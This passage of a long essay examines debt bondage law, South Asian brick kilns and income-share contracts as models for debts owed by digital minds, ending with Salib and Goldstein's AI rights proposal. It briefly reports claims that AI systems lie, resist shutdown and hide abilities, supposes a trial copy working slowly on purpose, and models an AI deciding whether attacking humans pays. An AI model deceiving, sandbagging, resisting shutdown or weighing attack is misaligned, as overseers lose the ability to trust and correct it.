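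A creditor that is also the host and the employer may not need to threaten the mind, which knows that if it resigns, its wages will end and it will soon stop running. In *Reynolds*, the Court looked at how Alabama's whole system operated, and a court that took the same approach here would be suspicious of this arrangement. Prepaid time on an independent host would help a mind that wants to quit, just as it would help a new copy looking for a better offer.

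A creditor could also edit the mind so that it no longer wanted to leave. The prosecutors in *Kozminski* thought the couple had taken away the two farm workers' wish to leave, but editing would do this more reliably and perhaps without any threat. The mind could then say truthfully that it was free to go and preferred to stay. Under *Bailey*, past consent carries little weight because the test is whether the worker can leave now, but an edited mind might pass that test. A law for digital workers would therefore need a separate ban on creditors altering a debtor's wishes in order to keep it working.

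Even that ban would not cover a developer that gave a mind a strong desire to serve during its original training. The mind would have had no earlier wish to leave that someone could remove, and it would never have stopped working and been forced to resume. Peonage law therefore offers much less protection to a mind designed never to want to quit than it can offer to a worker who wants to.

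## Debt bondage in international law and in the brick kilns

A debtor who is legally free to quit can still owe money for life if her creditor sets her wage and keeps the accounts. The American rule on compelled work protects her freedom to stop working. The international definition of debt bondage also covers how the creditor credits her work against the debt, and the brick kilns of South Asia show how much this can affect whether a worker ever pays off what she owes.

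### The 1956 definition

The United Nations' *Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery*, which states adopted in Geneva in 1956, defines debt bondage in its first article. The definition starts with a debtor who pledges services as security for a debt. They may be his own services or those of "a person under his control", so a father who pledges his children's work is covered. The pledge counts as debt bondage if it fails either of two tests:

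1. **Crediting:** the creditor must put the value of the work, "as reasonably assessed", towards paying off the debt.
2. **Limits:** the length and nature of the work must be "limited and defined".

Suppose a man's work is worth $50 a day after the cost of his keep. He is in debt bondage if the lender credits only $10 of that toward his debt, even if the arrangement ends on a fixed date. He is also in debt bondage if the lender credits the full $50 but can keep him indefinitely and give him any task.

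Neither test requires force, and a debtor's agreement is no defence. The convention also obliges states to punish anyone who induces another person to enter debt bondage, so a lender can commit an offence by persuasion alone. Its main weakness is the lack of a deadline, since states must abolish the practice only "progressively and as soon as possible".

### Forced labour and consent

The Forced Labour Convention, which the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted in 1930, defines forced labour as work exacted "under the menace of any penalty" from a person who has not offered it voluntarily. A man who willingly works off a dishonestly counted debt may therefore be in debt bondage without doing forced labour. Forced labour can also occur without debt bondage, as when an employer credits a woman fairly for a fixed term but locks the gate when she tries to leave.

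Article 8 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) bans slavery, servitude and forced labour. It allows exceptions to the ban on forced labour, such as military service and work as punishment for a crime, but none to the ban on servitude, which most lawyers take to include debt bondage. While drafting the article, states rejected a proposal to ban only "involuntary" servitude, because they thought nobody should be able to contract themselves into bondage. Article 11 bans imprisoning people merely because they can't fulfil a contract.

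In *Chowdury and Others v. Greece* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered how much a worker's consent matters. The case concerned 42 Bangladeshi migrants who picked strawberries at Manolada without work permits. Their employers promised €22 for a seven-hour day, then made them work twelve hours a day under armed guard and did not pay them. The employers warned the workers that they would get their wages only if they kept working. When a large group of workers demanded their money in April 2013, a guard opened fire and wounded about 30 people.

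A Greek court acquitted the employers of human trafficking, reasoning that the workers could have left. The European Court ruled that the men had been doing forced labour and that Greece had failed to protect them. It held that a worker's earlier consent does not rule out forced labour, and that people do not offer their work voluntarily if an employer takes advantage of their vulnerability to exploit them. The men may have arrived willingly, but they stayed because they feared they would never be paid if they left. The European Court did not call this servitude, because the men were seasonal workers with no reason to think their situation was permanent.

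None of the men was working off a debt. Their employers owed them money, and the unpaid wages kept them on the farm.

### How common it is

Withholding wages is also the most common form of coercion worldwide. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (ILO, Walk Free and IOM, 2022) estimates that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. Among adults whom private employers forced to work outside the sex trade, 36 per cent had their wages withheld, a tenth faced a financial penalty for leaving early, and only 5 per cent faced threats to increase a debt or similar manipulation.

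Roughly 3.3 million of the same adults, about one-fifth, were in debt bondage. The share was highest in mining, at 43 per cent, and lowest in manufacturing, at 14 per cent. The total leaves out some people who would meet the 1956 definition, because ILO, Walk Free and IOM counted debt bondage only where someone used the debt to coerce a worker. A labourer who worked for years to pay off a falsified debt, without being coerced through the debt, would not be counted.

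### Advances and accounts in the kilns

At a brick kiln, families mould wet clay into bricks by hand and leave them to dry before other workers fire them. Anti-Slavery International's *Slavery in India's Brick Kilns & the Payment System* (2017) draws on a 2016 study of 383 people who had worked at kilns in Punjab, India, 339 of them brick moulders. All the moulders came from disadvantaged castes and classes. A partner organisation also interviewed more than 3,000 workers and surveyed 208 kilns.

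The debt begins before the season does. A labour contractor comes to a village, offers work and lends the family money. Of the men in the study, 96 per cent had taken such an advance. Most families from other states received between 5,000 and 20,000 rupees (about $77 to $310), and some received more. They then moved to the kiln for eight to ten months. The owner gave them a small allowance for food every week or two and kept the rest of their wages until the season ended, when he worked out their pay as

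bricks made × piece rate − advance − allowances − other deductions.

The owner could alter every part of this sum. He kept the count of bricks, and families who disagreed with it could do little. Eighty-four per cent of workers received a lower piece rate than they had agreed at the start. If a couple have made 200,000 bricks, a last-minute cut of 50 rupees per thousand costs them 10,000 rupees. All workers paid for their own transport, and nine in ten paid for electricity and equipment.

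Even the official piece rate came to less than the minimum wage for skilled workers paid by the hour. In September 2016 the rate was about 579 rupees per thousand bricks. One person makes about 59 bricks an hour, so would earn 34 rupees an hour, compared with the minimum of 44. A third of the moulders reported receiving less than the official piece rate.

The advances were fairly small compared with what families earned. Families took home an average of 46,000 rupees after all deductions. If a family with a 20,000-rupee advance took home that amount after eight months, it had earned 66,000 rupees beyond its allowances and other costs, or 8,250 a month. At that rate, it had covered the advance in less than two and a half months, and the owner owed the family money for the rest of the season.

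This helps to explain why owners rarely need to lock workers in. A family that leaves after six months loses several months' pay. Only 27 per cent of the men said the kiln had registered them as employees, and an owner can deny that an unregistered worker was ever employed there. According to Anti-Slavery International, owners justify the system as a way to help workers save. Families do go home with a lump sum, but they could also save from monthly wages, and would then know how much they had.

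*State of Compliance with Decent Work Principles in Pakistans Brick Kiln Sector* (2021) explains that workers in Pakistan call the advance *peshgi* and the person who manages the kiln's money the *munshi*. Debts there can be much larger. One worker told the newspaper Dawn that he had taken 300,000 rupees and earned 550 rupees per thousand bricks. He would have to make about 545,000 bricks to repay the advance. An Indian study found that a couple could make about 1,300 a day. At that pace, repayment would take 420 working days if all the family's pay went toward the debt. If three-quarters of the pay went on living costs, it would take about 1,680 days, or seven seasons of 240 days.

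A debt that size may also keep growing. Al Jazeera's *The spiralling debt trapping Pakistan's brick kiln workers* attributes the growth to high interest, unlawful deductions and forged entries in books that the workers never see. Illness and other emergencies add to the debt. Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health's *Results from the Field* (2024) describes kiln workers in Sindh province who had no work for four or five months after the 2022 floods. They were grateful to owners who lent them money, but some now owed as much as 500,000 rupees. Owners also stopped some indebted families from moving away, and those families had to camp on roads that were still above the water.

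In early 2023 the same researchers, working with the Aga Khan University, surveyed two samples of 800 Sindh kiln workers. In the sample drawn from households at randomly chosen kilns, 16.5 per cent met a standard threshold for forced labour, compared with 33.6 per cent in the sample recruited through workers' own contacts. The researchers suggest that the interview location may have affected the answers, and people may well disclose less when the owner is nearby.

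More than 90 per cent of Pakistani kiln workers are thought to have taken an advance, so even the higher figure implies that many borrowers are not in forced labour. *Brick kiln workers and debt trap in Pakistani Punjab*, an anthropological essay published by openDemocracy and based on fieldwork in 2015 and 2016, objects to describing all of these workers as "modern-day slaves" in need of rescue. An advance may be the best option available to a family with a hospital bill and no access to bank credit, but that doesn't excuse an owner who later falsifies the account.

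### Higher output without better conditions

A lender might expect more productive debtors to get free sooner. Miller, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity gains and work conditions in coercive labor markets*, tested a related idea at 246 kilns in Bangladesh. They randomly chose some owners to train in better ways to stack bricks and feed coal. A second group got the same training plus advice on motivating workers with bonuses and better conditions, and a third got neither.

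The new methods saved coal and produced more high-quality bricks, but the researchers found no improvement in wages, health, child labour or coercion, even where owners had received the advice about workers. The trial covered one season and could reliably detect only changes of about 18 per cent or more in the number of trafficking indicators, so it may have missed small improvements. Still, the results suggest that owners can keep the gains when workers cannot leave. Similarly, a digital mind whose creator sets its wage might learn to work twice as fast without reducing its debt.

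### Debts that pass to children

A kiln debt affects children long before they could inherit it. The owner pays the family as a unit, usually through the father, so a family that is behind on its debt can make more bricks only by working longer or putting its children to work. In the Indian study, 65 to 80 per cent of children aged 5 to 14 living at the kilns worked seven to nine hours a day. In Afghanistan, a survey reported in UN News' *Most workers in Afghan brick kilns are bonded child labourers* found that 56 per cent of brick makers were under 18. Their families had borrowed for basic necessities, medical bills, weddings and funerals.

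When a parent dies or becomes too ill to work, the kiln owner may transfer the balance to a son or daughter. Under ordinary debt law, a bank can claim against what a dead borrower owned, but it cannot make his children pay the rest out of their wages. The kiln owner can make them pay because the family lives on his land, can't check his books and often has nowhere else to go. According to the ILO, Walk Free and IOM, fewer bonded workers are born into such debts than become bonded in other ways.

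Researchers treat inherited bondage as especially serious. Under the criteria Miller and colleagues used, hereditary bondage is enough by itself to classify a worker as trafficked, while withheld wages count only alongside other signs of coercion. A kiln child's inherited debt has no legal force in India or Pakistan, unlike the service that American gradual-abolition laws imposed on children.

### Cancelling the debt

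India's Bonded Labour System (Abolition) Act of 1976 freed every bonded labourer and cancelled whatever they still owed. Creditors could no longer sue for a bonded debt, and accepting a payment towards one became a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Under the Act, a loan is a bonded debt if, because of it, the debtor works for little or no pay, or loses the freedom to change jobs, move about or sell what he makes at the market price. Inherited obligations also count. If a labourer says that a debt is bonded, the creditor has to prove that it isn't.

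Cancelling the debt goes further than American law, under which the creditor can still sue for the money. Cancellation makes sense where the creditor kept the accounts, because a court might never find out what the worker owed. It also removes the threat of a lawsuit, which can frighten workers into staying if they cannot read the contract.

India's Supreme Court has strengthened the Act. In a 1982 case about construction workers, it held that poverty can compel people as effectively as force, so work for less than the minimum wage is forced labour. In *Bandhua Mukti Morcha v. Union of India* (1984), it ruled that courts should presume a forced labourer is working because of an advance, and is therefore bonded, unless the employer or the state proves otherwise.

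Pakistan's parliament passed a law with the same name in 1992, four years after kiln families sent the country's chief justice a telegram asking for protection. It also frees the workers and cancels their debts, and it punishes anyone who compels bonded labour with two to five years in prison or a fine.

Both countries have enforced these laws poorly. In 2016 India's government set a target of releasing about 18 million people from bondage by 2030, but it counted only about 315,000 released between 1978 and early 2023. Anti-Slavery International reports that fewer than one in five of 208 kilns in Indian Punjab displayed the minimum wage, and none displayed the name of the labour inspector. *Bonded labour and donkey ownership in the brick kilns of India* describes debt bondage as still endemic in the industry. In Sindh, the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health found that inspectors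 lacked money and sometimes colluded with owners. *Study reveals plight of brick kiln workers* (Baig, 2025) reports that a Lahore High Court judge, speaking at the launch of a 2025 study of kilns in Pakistani Punjab, called the abuses there a reminder of "unfinished work".

Even without corruption, a freed family still has no savings, and the next illness may send it back to the same contractor. Some critics object that cancelling debts leaves such families worse off, because lenders who expect to lose their money will not lend. The economist Garance Genicot answered in 2002 that the option of bonded labour can itself drive away better lenders, because a borrower who can always turn to a landlord has less to lose by defaulting on a bank. Banning bondage could therefore increase ordinary credit. But her argument depends on other lenders being willing to lend, and many villages have few of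 them.

### Two creation contracts

The difference between a fair creation debt and debt bondage can depend on a few lines in the accounts. Suppose a copy's hardware costs $20,000, it needs $20,000 a year to run, and other employers would pay it $30,000 a year. Two creators make such copies and have them work off the cost at 5 per cent interest.

| | Open contract | Captive contract |
|---|---|---|
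| Charge for hardware | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Wage credited each year | $30,000 | $22,000 |
| Running costs charged each year | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| Change in the debt in the first year | falls by $9,000 | grows by $3,500 |
| When the work ends | on full payment, or after three years at the latest | on full payment |
| Debt after ten years | none; cleared in just over two years | about $74,000 |

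The open contract passes the crediting test because the creator credits the work at its market value. It passes the limits test if it states what the work is and how many hours it takes. The copy would also need the right to quit, which neither test requires.

The captive contract fails both tests. The creator underpays the copy, overcharges it for the machine and its upkeep, and adds the shortfall to the debt. After ten years the copy has produced $100,000 beyond its true running costs, five times the price of its hardware, and it owes more than twice what it did at the start. As at the kilns, the creditor only needs to control both what the debtor is paid and what it is charged, and can do this without threats or a high interest rate.

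### What the definition leaves open

A creator could argue that the captive contract is not debt bondage, because the definition requires "a pledge by a debtor" and a new copy has pledged nothing. If the original signed the contract, the creator could say that the original pledged the services of someone who was never under her control. A court might reply that making a copy to work for its creditor in effect pledges its services. But on the literal wording, a copy that agreed to the debt has a clearer claim to protection than one that never agreed, which would have to rely instead on the bans on slavery and forced labour.

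The definition also includes no method for valuing work when wages collapse. If the market wage falls to $20,000, running costs use up all of it, and the debt grows even if the creator credits every hour honestly. Passing the crediting test then depends on whether a creditor may deduct the debtor's living costs first, and the convention has no rule on this. The limits test gives better protection here, since a contract with no end date fails it whatever the wage. But the convention sets no maximum length, so a fifty-year term with fair credit would technically pass.

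Debt bondage is harder to identify when it consists of repeated short contracts. Work at an Indian kiln ends each season, but a family that spends its savings before the next season will take another advance. A copy that finished the open contract with no savings and no new job would have to borrow again at once. If its creator were its only lender, it could go from one limited contract to the next for as long as it ran.

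A court would also need to know what the copy's work was worth, and the creator would hold most of the evidence. The Indian rule that makes the creditor prove a debt is not bonded would therefore suit these cases well. A creator who kept complete records and let the copy take outside offers could easily meet that burden, but one who set the wage himself and hid the accounts would lose the right to collect the debt.

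## Income shares instead of loans

Unlike a loan, an income share leaves a copy with no unpaid balance that can grow when its wage falls. Milton Friedman proposed income shares for students in *The Role of Government in Education* (1955). He wanted to explain why so few people borrowed to train as doctors or lawyers even though the training paid so well. He estimated that American professionals in the 1930s needed to earn at most 70 per cent more than other workers to cover the cost of their training, but they earned two to three times as much.

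Friedman thought fixed loans were a poor way to pay for training, because a lender can't seize a medical education the way it can seize a mortgaged building. Graduates' incomes also vary widely, so many borrowers would default, and lenders would have to charge everyone a high interest rate to cover the defaults. He suggested that investors instead "buy" a share in a student's earning prospects, much as shareholders buy part of a company. Graduates who did well would pay back more than they received, which would cover the losses on those who did badly.

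He saw no legal obstacle to such contracts, though he acknowledged that they were economically equivalent to buying part of someone's earning capacity "and thus to partial slavery". He still hoped private investors would offer them, and thought the government could do so if they didn't.

Only one of his two reasons, the uncertainty of future income, applies fully to digital minds. A copy's future wage is at least as uncertain as a graduate's. But a lender can take back the machine the copy runs on, so the loan is better secured than one to a medical student.

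### How a share moves the risk

The Richmond Fed describes a typical modern contract in which a student receives $10,000 and pays 5 per cent of her income for ten years, up to a total of $20,000. If she earns $20,000 a year, she pays back $10,000 and the investor makes no profit. If she earns $40,000, she pays $20,000. If she earns $80,000, she reaches the cap in five years. With a loan, she would owe the same amount in all three cases. Most contracts also have an income floor, below which the student pays nothing.

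The investor can accept this risk because it funds many students and can make a fair guess at how they will do on average, even though it cannot tell which of them will do badly.

### Yale's shared debt

Yale University tried a version of Friedman's idea in 1971, with the economist James Tobin as senior adviser. *The Yale Tuition Postponement Seminar* (Yale University, 1972) explains that for each $1,000 of tuition a student postponed, she would pay 0.4 per cent of her yearly income after graduation. A graduate who had postponed $5,000 and earned $30,000 a year therefore owed $600 a year. Even a graduate with no income owed $29 a year per $1,000 postponed, which would just return that sum over 35 years.

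Unusually, students borrowed as a group. Everyone kept paying until the whole group had repaid Yale, with interest, or until 35 years had passed. A graduate could leave early by paying 150 per cent of her own debt plus interest. Yale expected each group to finish in about 26 years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Plan Opens Option* (1971).

Suppose 100 graduates owe $10,000 each, including interest, and 20 of them never pay anything. If 20 high earners each pay the maximum of $15,000, the extra $5,000 from each covers half of the missing $200,000. The other 60 graduates have to cover the rest, so they pay about $11,670 each.

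About 3,300 people joined before Yale closed the plan in 1978. The Yale Daily News reports that inflation, defaults and changes in tax law kept the groups in debt much longer than members had expected. Many wealthier graduates bought themselves out, which left those with lower incomes to cover the defaulters' debts. After threats of lawsuits, Yale agreed to a partial bailout in 1999 and ended the payments in 2001.

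A Yale graduate could pay her share every year and still not know when her payments would end, because that depended on what her classmates earned and whether they paid. Copies in a clan that shares its debts would have the same problem. They would also get less insurance from sharing than Yale's graduates, who went into many different careers. If a thousand copies of one lawyer pool their debts and lawyers' wages fall, all thousand lose income at once.

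### Purdue and BloomTech

Later schemes made each student responsible only for her own contract. Purdue University launched one called Back a Boiler in 2016. Students paid a share of their income for ten years, starting six months after graduation, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Millions Raised For ‘Back a Boiler’*. The scheme eventually registered at least 1,200 contracts.

Purdue described the scheme as "not a loan", but the Purdue Research Foundation set the terms using loan rates as a guide. These were 6.31 per cent for federal loans to parents and 9 to 10 per cent for private student loans. The Hechinger Report interviewed Grace Gusler, who took $5,000 after her first year. She was paying just over 2 per cent of her income, about $80 a month, and expected to pay more than $10,000 in total. If she graduated three years after taking the money, those payments are equivalent to roughly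 9 per cent interest. She found them manageable but regretted the contract, because she would have to pay the full $12,500 cap to leave it early.

Purdue stopped enrolling students in income-share agreements in June 2022. Its new servicing company would manage existing agreements but not create new ones, according to *Purdue University Suspends Income-Share Agreements, Its Loan Alternative* (Tamez-Robledo, 2022). The head of Purdue's research foundation told The Hechinger Report that federal action against another provider had also interrupted talks with investors.

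The coding school BloomTech, formerly called Lambda School, issued more than 11,000 income-share agreements between 2017 and 2023. Most of its students had too little money to pay the usual $20,000 tuition in advance. The *Consent Order* (2024) of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the terms. A graduate with a related job that paid at least $50,000 a year owed 17 per cent of her pre-tax income. Her obligation ended after 24 monthly payments, $30,000 in total payments or five years, whichever came first.

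A graduate who missed one payment or failed to report a change in income was in default and immediately owed the full $30,000, so these terms were less protective than they look. BloomTech sold many of the contracts to investors soon after students signed them, usually for $7,000 to $10,000 each, even though it advertised that it would be paid only when its students were. Graduates who completed their payments paid about $24,000 on average, so the investors evidently expected many others to pay little or nothing.

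The school claimed that at least 71 per cent of its graduates found jobs, and at one time claimed 86 per cent, but it privately reported rates closer to 50 per cent to investors. In April 2024 the bureau permanently banned BloomTech from consumer lending and banned its chief executive, Austen Allred, from student lending for ten years. BloomTech paid a penalty of $64,235 and Allred paid $100,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order also cancelled or reduced some graduates' debts, but only where BloomTech still owned the contract.

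BloomTech's contracts also lacked a federally required notice that lets borrowers raise their complaints about the seller against whoever buys the debt. A copy would need the same protection, so that if its creator promised training and never provided it, the copy could use that as a defence against an investor who had bought the income share.

### Are income shares loans?

The bureau first answered this question in a case against Better Future Forward, a nonprofit whose contracts stated in capital letters that they were not loans. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2021) found that they were loans, because students received money for their education and put off paying for it. The cap on a student's payments also grew each year, as a debt grows with interest. The organisation therefore had to disclose the cost as other lenders do. It also had to stop adding 10 per cent to the sum it had advanced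 when it calculated the cap, because the bureau considered this addition an illegal penalty for early repayment.

In March 2022 the US Department of Education told colleges to treat income shares as private education loans. California and Illinois had classed them as loans the previous year. The Student Borrower Protection Center (2022), an advocacy group, called Purdue's conduct unlawful and wanted the students' money refunded.

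In 2026 an American company that offers income shares should therefore expect regulators to treat them as credit, but the two orders are settlements that bind only the parties to them. The bureau's page on the BloomTech order (2024) was still online in August 2026, but the bureau can end such orders early. It did so in an unrelated credit-reporting case in November 2025, according to The National Law Review's *CFPB Terminates 2023 Consent Order Against a National Consumer Reporting Agency* (2025).

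If a court treated a copy's income share as a loan, the copy would probably have a right to clear information about what the loan would cost. But the copy could also be worse off, since American borrowers often still owe private education loans after bankruptcy. Much of the cost of creating a copy is for hardware, however, so rules on education loans might cover only the part of the debt that paid for training.

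### Who signs up, and how hard they work

An investor who offers everyone the same share faces adverse selection: the offer appeals most to the people on whom the investor is likely to lose money. Students who expect to become rich will prefer a fixed loan, while those who expect to earn little will prefer to pay a percentage. The investor then has to raise the percentage, which drives away more of the high earners.

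Tobin gave this as a reason not to let all of Yale's students choose between a loan and a share. The evidence that it happened at Yale is mixed. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *The Yale Tuition Postponement Option* claims there was "a fair bit" of it but gives no figures. Yale's own account of the first year found no sign that future doctors and lawyers were avoiding the plan. There is better evidence that people who did well left early, which had much the same effect on those who remained.

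Investors also face moral hazard: a contract can change how people behave after they sign it. Friedman gave the example of someone who would do some extra work for $5 but not for less. If an investor takes a tenth of her earnings, she would keep only $4.50, so she turns the work down. A graduate might also choose a pleasant job with low pay over a dull one with high pay, because she shares the money with the investor but keeps all the pleasure.

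There is less evidence on the size of this effect. Sean Linehan, who had financed students at coding schools, told The Hechinger Report that fewer students finished their courses when they paid nothing in advance, but this is one businessman's impression. Moral hazard can also affect the school. Once BloomTech had sold a student's contract, it had much less financial reason to help her find a job.

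### Testing an identical copy

Copying would change both problems. An investor could pay for a trial copy of a mind, let it work for a month and see what it earned before financing others. The investor would then know almost as much about the copies' abilities as the copies themselves did, so adverse selection would largely disappear. The investor could also set a separate price for each original, which Tobin explained Yale could not do for every student.

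Accurate prices would not always help the copies, because the investor could leave them only their minimum, as a lender with the same results could. If only the investor saw the results, it would know more than the copies about their worth. The copies would need to see the results and show them to rival investors. The trial copy is also a person, so it needs wages and somewhere to go when the month ends.

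A trial would reveal much less about later wages, because nobody can learn from a month's work today what lawyers will earn in five years. The investor would have to spread its money over many originals and occupations, since financing more copies of the same lawyer would not reduce this risk.

Testing would make moral hazard easier to measure, though it would not remove it. The investor could run trial copies with income shares of zero, 20 and 40 per cent and compare how hard they worked. But a trial copy might work slowly on purpose if it knew that good results would mean worse terms for later copies.

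After the contract began, the investor might want to charge a copy that earned less than the trial copy as if it had earned the same amount. This would turn the income share back into a fixed debt, and a copy that chose easier work or ran more slowly would fall behind on it. An investor that wanted a share of actual earnings would have to accept that some copies would choose to earn less.

### Why the floor matters more than the name

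The copy in the earlier loan example owes 30,000 at 10 per cent interest, earns 20,000 a year and needs at least 15,000. To repay the loan in ten equal yearly payments, it would pay

30,000 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−10) ≈ 4,880

each year, which is 24.4 per cent of its wage. A 24.4 per cent income share for ten years would therefore cost it the same, as long as its wage stayed at 20,000. The table shows what the copy would have left at different wages. In the last column, the investor takes 24.4 per cent but must reduce the payment if it would leave the copy with less than 15,000.

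| Yearly wage | Left after the loan payment | Left after the share | Left after the share with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 20,120 | 18,900 | 18,900 |
| 20,000 | 15,120 | 15,120 | 15,120 |
| 18,000 | 13,120 | 13,610 | 15,000 |
| 16,000 | 11,120 | 12,100 | 15,000 |

If the wage falls to 18,000, the share takes about 4,390 and leaves the copy 13,610, which is below its minimum and only 490 more than it would have with the loan. Under an income share, the investor bears the same percentage of any fall in the wage as it receives of the wage. Here that is about a quarter, so the copy still bears about three-quarters of the fall.

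The floor makes a much bigger difference, because it limits the payment to 3,000 and leaves the copy its 15,000. A loan with the same floor would also take 3,000, so the copy would be equally well off under either contract that year. But at that wage the copy would never pay off the loan, whereas the income share would end after ten years.

Investors would charge for this protection. Suppose the wage is equally likely to be 18,000 or 22,000 for the whole ten years. With the floor, the investor gets 3,000 a year in the bad case, so it needs about 6,760 a year in the good case to earn the same average return as without the floor. The share would have to rise from 24.4 to about 30.7 per cent. The copy would still keep at least 15,000 a year in both cases.

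A badly designed floor can leave people with less money when they earn more. A BloomTech graduate who earned $49,000 owed nothing, but one who earned $50,000 owed $8,500 a year and kept only $41,500. Friedman's version avoided this by taking a percentage only of earnings above the floor. That would work well for a highly paid copy but not for the one in the table. Its wage is only 5,000 above its minimum, so to recover 30,000 with 10 per cent interest, the investor would need about 98 per cent of that surplus for ten years, or 60 per cent of it forever. A copy that kept only 2 per cent of any pay rise would have almost no reason to seek one. Such a copy can barely afford to repay its creation under any contract.

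### Is a share in a person part-ownership?

Friedman's remark about partial slavery suggests an objection to income shares even if the terms are generous. A copy that owes 24.4 per cent of its wage spends nearly ten hours of a forty-hour week working for the investor. If owning the copy outright would be wrong, owning a quarter of what it produces may also seem wrong. Robert Nozick objected similarly to taxes on earnings, which he thought made other people part-owners of the taxpayer.

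The usual reply is that the investor gets money but no control. The investor can't tell the copy where to work, stop it from quitting or punish it for resting. In Hanson's terms, an income share transfers part of the right to a person's income but none of the rights over her actions or pain. The investor is like a shareholder without a vote, except that a person, unlike a company, doesn't exist to make money for shareholders.

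This is a good answer for most student contracts, but investors still have reasons to want some control. They need to know what the debtor earns, and they lose money if she moves to a lower-paid job. Friedman himself imagined an insurance company that advertised the doctors it had financed and sold services to "its" physicians. An investor that also owned a copy's hardware could go much further. It could, for example, slow the copy down after it refused a promotion. The answer works only if the contract and the law prevent this, so the investor should have no say over the copy's work, its speed or where it runs.

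Tobin described Yale's students as selling "a sort of equity in themselves". A copy whose original signed the contract has not sold anything, so even a small income share that gives its holder no control would need the copy's own agreement.

### Shares in later copies

An investor who holds a share in one mind may also claim a share in its later copies, just as shareholders normally receive shares in both parts when a company splits in two. But a company that splits divides its business between the parts, whereas a mind that makes a copy keeps all of its own ability to earn. If the 24.4 per cent share applied to 1,024 copies that each earned 20,000 a year, the investor would receive about 5 million a year from a single payment of 30,000.

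Later copies would also need money for their own machines. If a second investor took another 24.4 per cent, a copy earning 20,000 would keep only 10,240. Nobody could finance such a copy unless the first investor gave up its claim, so the first investor would in effect have a veto over further copying.

If the share never applied to later copies, however, an indebted mind could make a copy, pass its clients on to it and stop working. The investor's quarter of the original mind's income would then be worth nothing. To deal with this, the contract could require a copy that took over its predecessor's job or clients to take over the remaining payments too, with the investor's total still limited to the original cap. A copy that found its own work would owe the first investor nothing. This rule would be hard to apply to a trained system that a developer runs as thousands of identical instances,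 because they may all share the same work from the start.

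## Paying AI developers from their systems' earnings

The current proposal closest to a creation debt comes from the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. Their *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) argues that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They mean systems that are at least as capable as humans, make long-term plans and have some goals their developers did not intend. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of a second article, they say they think companies would still build such systems, because the law could compensate developers, "possibly" with a share of their creations' earnings. The short version sets no rate, time limit or cap.

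Salib was more specific when he spoke to Daniel Filan in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP, though he was thinking aloud. He imagined a system that owed its creator 15 or 20 per cent of its revenue until investors had made 100 times their money. He thought that a system, if it could choose before it existed, would prefer this to never existing. That may be true, but a lender could use the same argument to defend almost any price.

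If investors put in $500 million, a hundredfold return would be $50 billion. A system that paid them 15 per cent of its earnings would have to earn about $333 billion before it was free of the claim. Salib described this return as repaying the cost of creation, but it would match the cost only if 99 out of 100 such investments failed completely and the one successful system paid for the failures as well as itself.

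He modeled the cap on OpenAI's, which limited early investors to 100 times their money, and remarked that it did not seem to have deterred anyone. But OpenAI replaced that arrangement with ordinary shares in 2025, and part of its funding from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the restructuring.

### A tax on peaceful trade

Salib and Goldstein's first reason for these rights is human safety. A developer today may switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from the developer's, which gives the system a reason to resist and humans a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. A promise not to attack would not help, because no court would survive the attack to enforce it.

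However, courts can enforce small bargains. Humans might give a system computing time in return for a cancer treatment. Each trade benefits both sides and can be repeated, so in the long run both gain more from peace than from winning a war. The argument applies only to systems that are powerful enough to be dangerous but still have something to fear from a war.

An earnings share takes some of the system's gains from this trade, as Salib acknowledged to Filan. Suppose trade is worth $10 million a year to a system. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, peace is worth $200 million to it, so it would not attack if it valued its chance of victory at $180 million. A permanent 15 per cent share of its gains would lower the value of peace to $170 million, so attacking would become the better choice. If the share ended after five years, peace would still be worth about $194 million. By Salib and Goldstein's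 reasoning, a permanent or long-lasting share could therefore defeat the purpose of the rights.

### Does unfree labour slow growth?

Their second reason is economic. They regard a system that owns nothing and cannot refuse work as an unfree labourer, and Windfall Trust's essay gives three examples of unfree labour harming whole economies. The economists Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that the abolition of Russian serfdom raised industrial output by 39 to 86 per cent and total output by nearly 18 per cent. Energy workers in East Germany's planned economy were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. In the Soviet Union, the 3 per cent of sown land that remained in private hands is supposed to have produced 40 to 60 per cent of the country's food.

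Salib and Goldstein say that slaveholders and lords often grew rich from unfree labour while everyone else became poorer. Workers had no reason to make an effort or invent anything, because someone else would take the result. Owners also kept them out of more valuable jobs. Similarly, OpenAI would be unlikely to let its best model do research for its competitor Anthropic. An owned worker also cannot make a binding contract or pay for the damage it causes.

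The Russian study is the best of this evidence, because the other two examples compare whole economic systems, which differed in prices, equipment and much else. Soviet households also used their private plots for labour-intensive foods such as vegetables and milk, and a more common estimate of the plots' share of farm output is about a quarter. Fogel and Engerman, by contrast, argued that slave plantations in the American South were 35 per cent more efficient than Northern family farms, though other historians have disputed this ever since. Even if they were right, force may work better for gang labour in a cotton field than for research.

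It is also unclear how far the history applies to AI. A serf wants to keep his harvest, but a developer might train a system to work hard without pay. Salib and Goldstein reply that nobody can do this reliably, and that present systems already lie, resist being turned off and hide their abilities. Their argument about effort therefore depends on how much a system's goals conflict with its owner's. Their argument about job allocation depends less on that conflict. Salib told Filan that even a perfectly loyal system would need prices to find out which work people valued most.

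They accept that AI systems would use resources humans might otherwise have had. If the systems consumed half of all output, people would be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been with unfree AI labour. If rights raised yearly growth from 3 to 5 per cent, that would take about 36 years, and many people alive at the start would not live to see the gain.

### Would an earnings share bring the problem back?

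A system that pays its developer 15 per cent of its earnings keeps 85 cents of each extra dollar, so it has much more reason to work hard than a serf whose lord takes everything extra he produces. Markevich and Zhuravskaya suggest that serfs limited their effort largely because landlords demanded more from those who produced more. An earnings share avoids this problem only if the developer cannot raise the rate after a good year.

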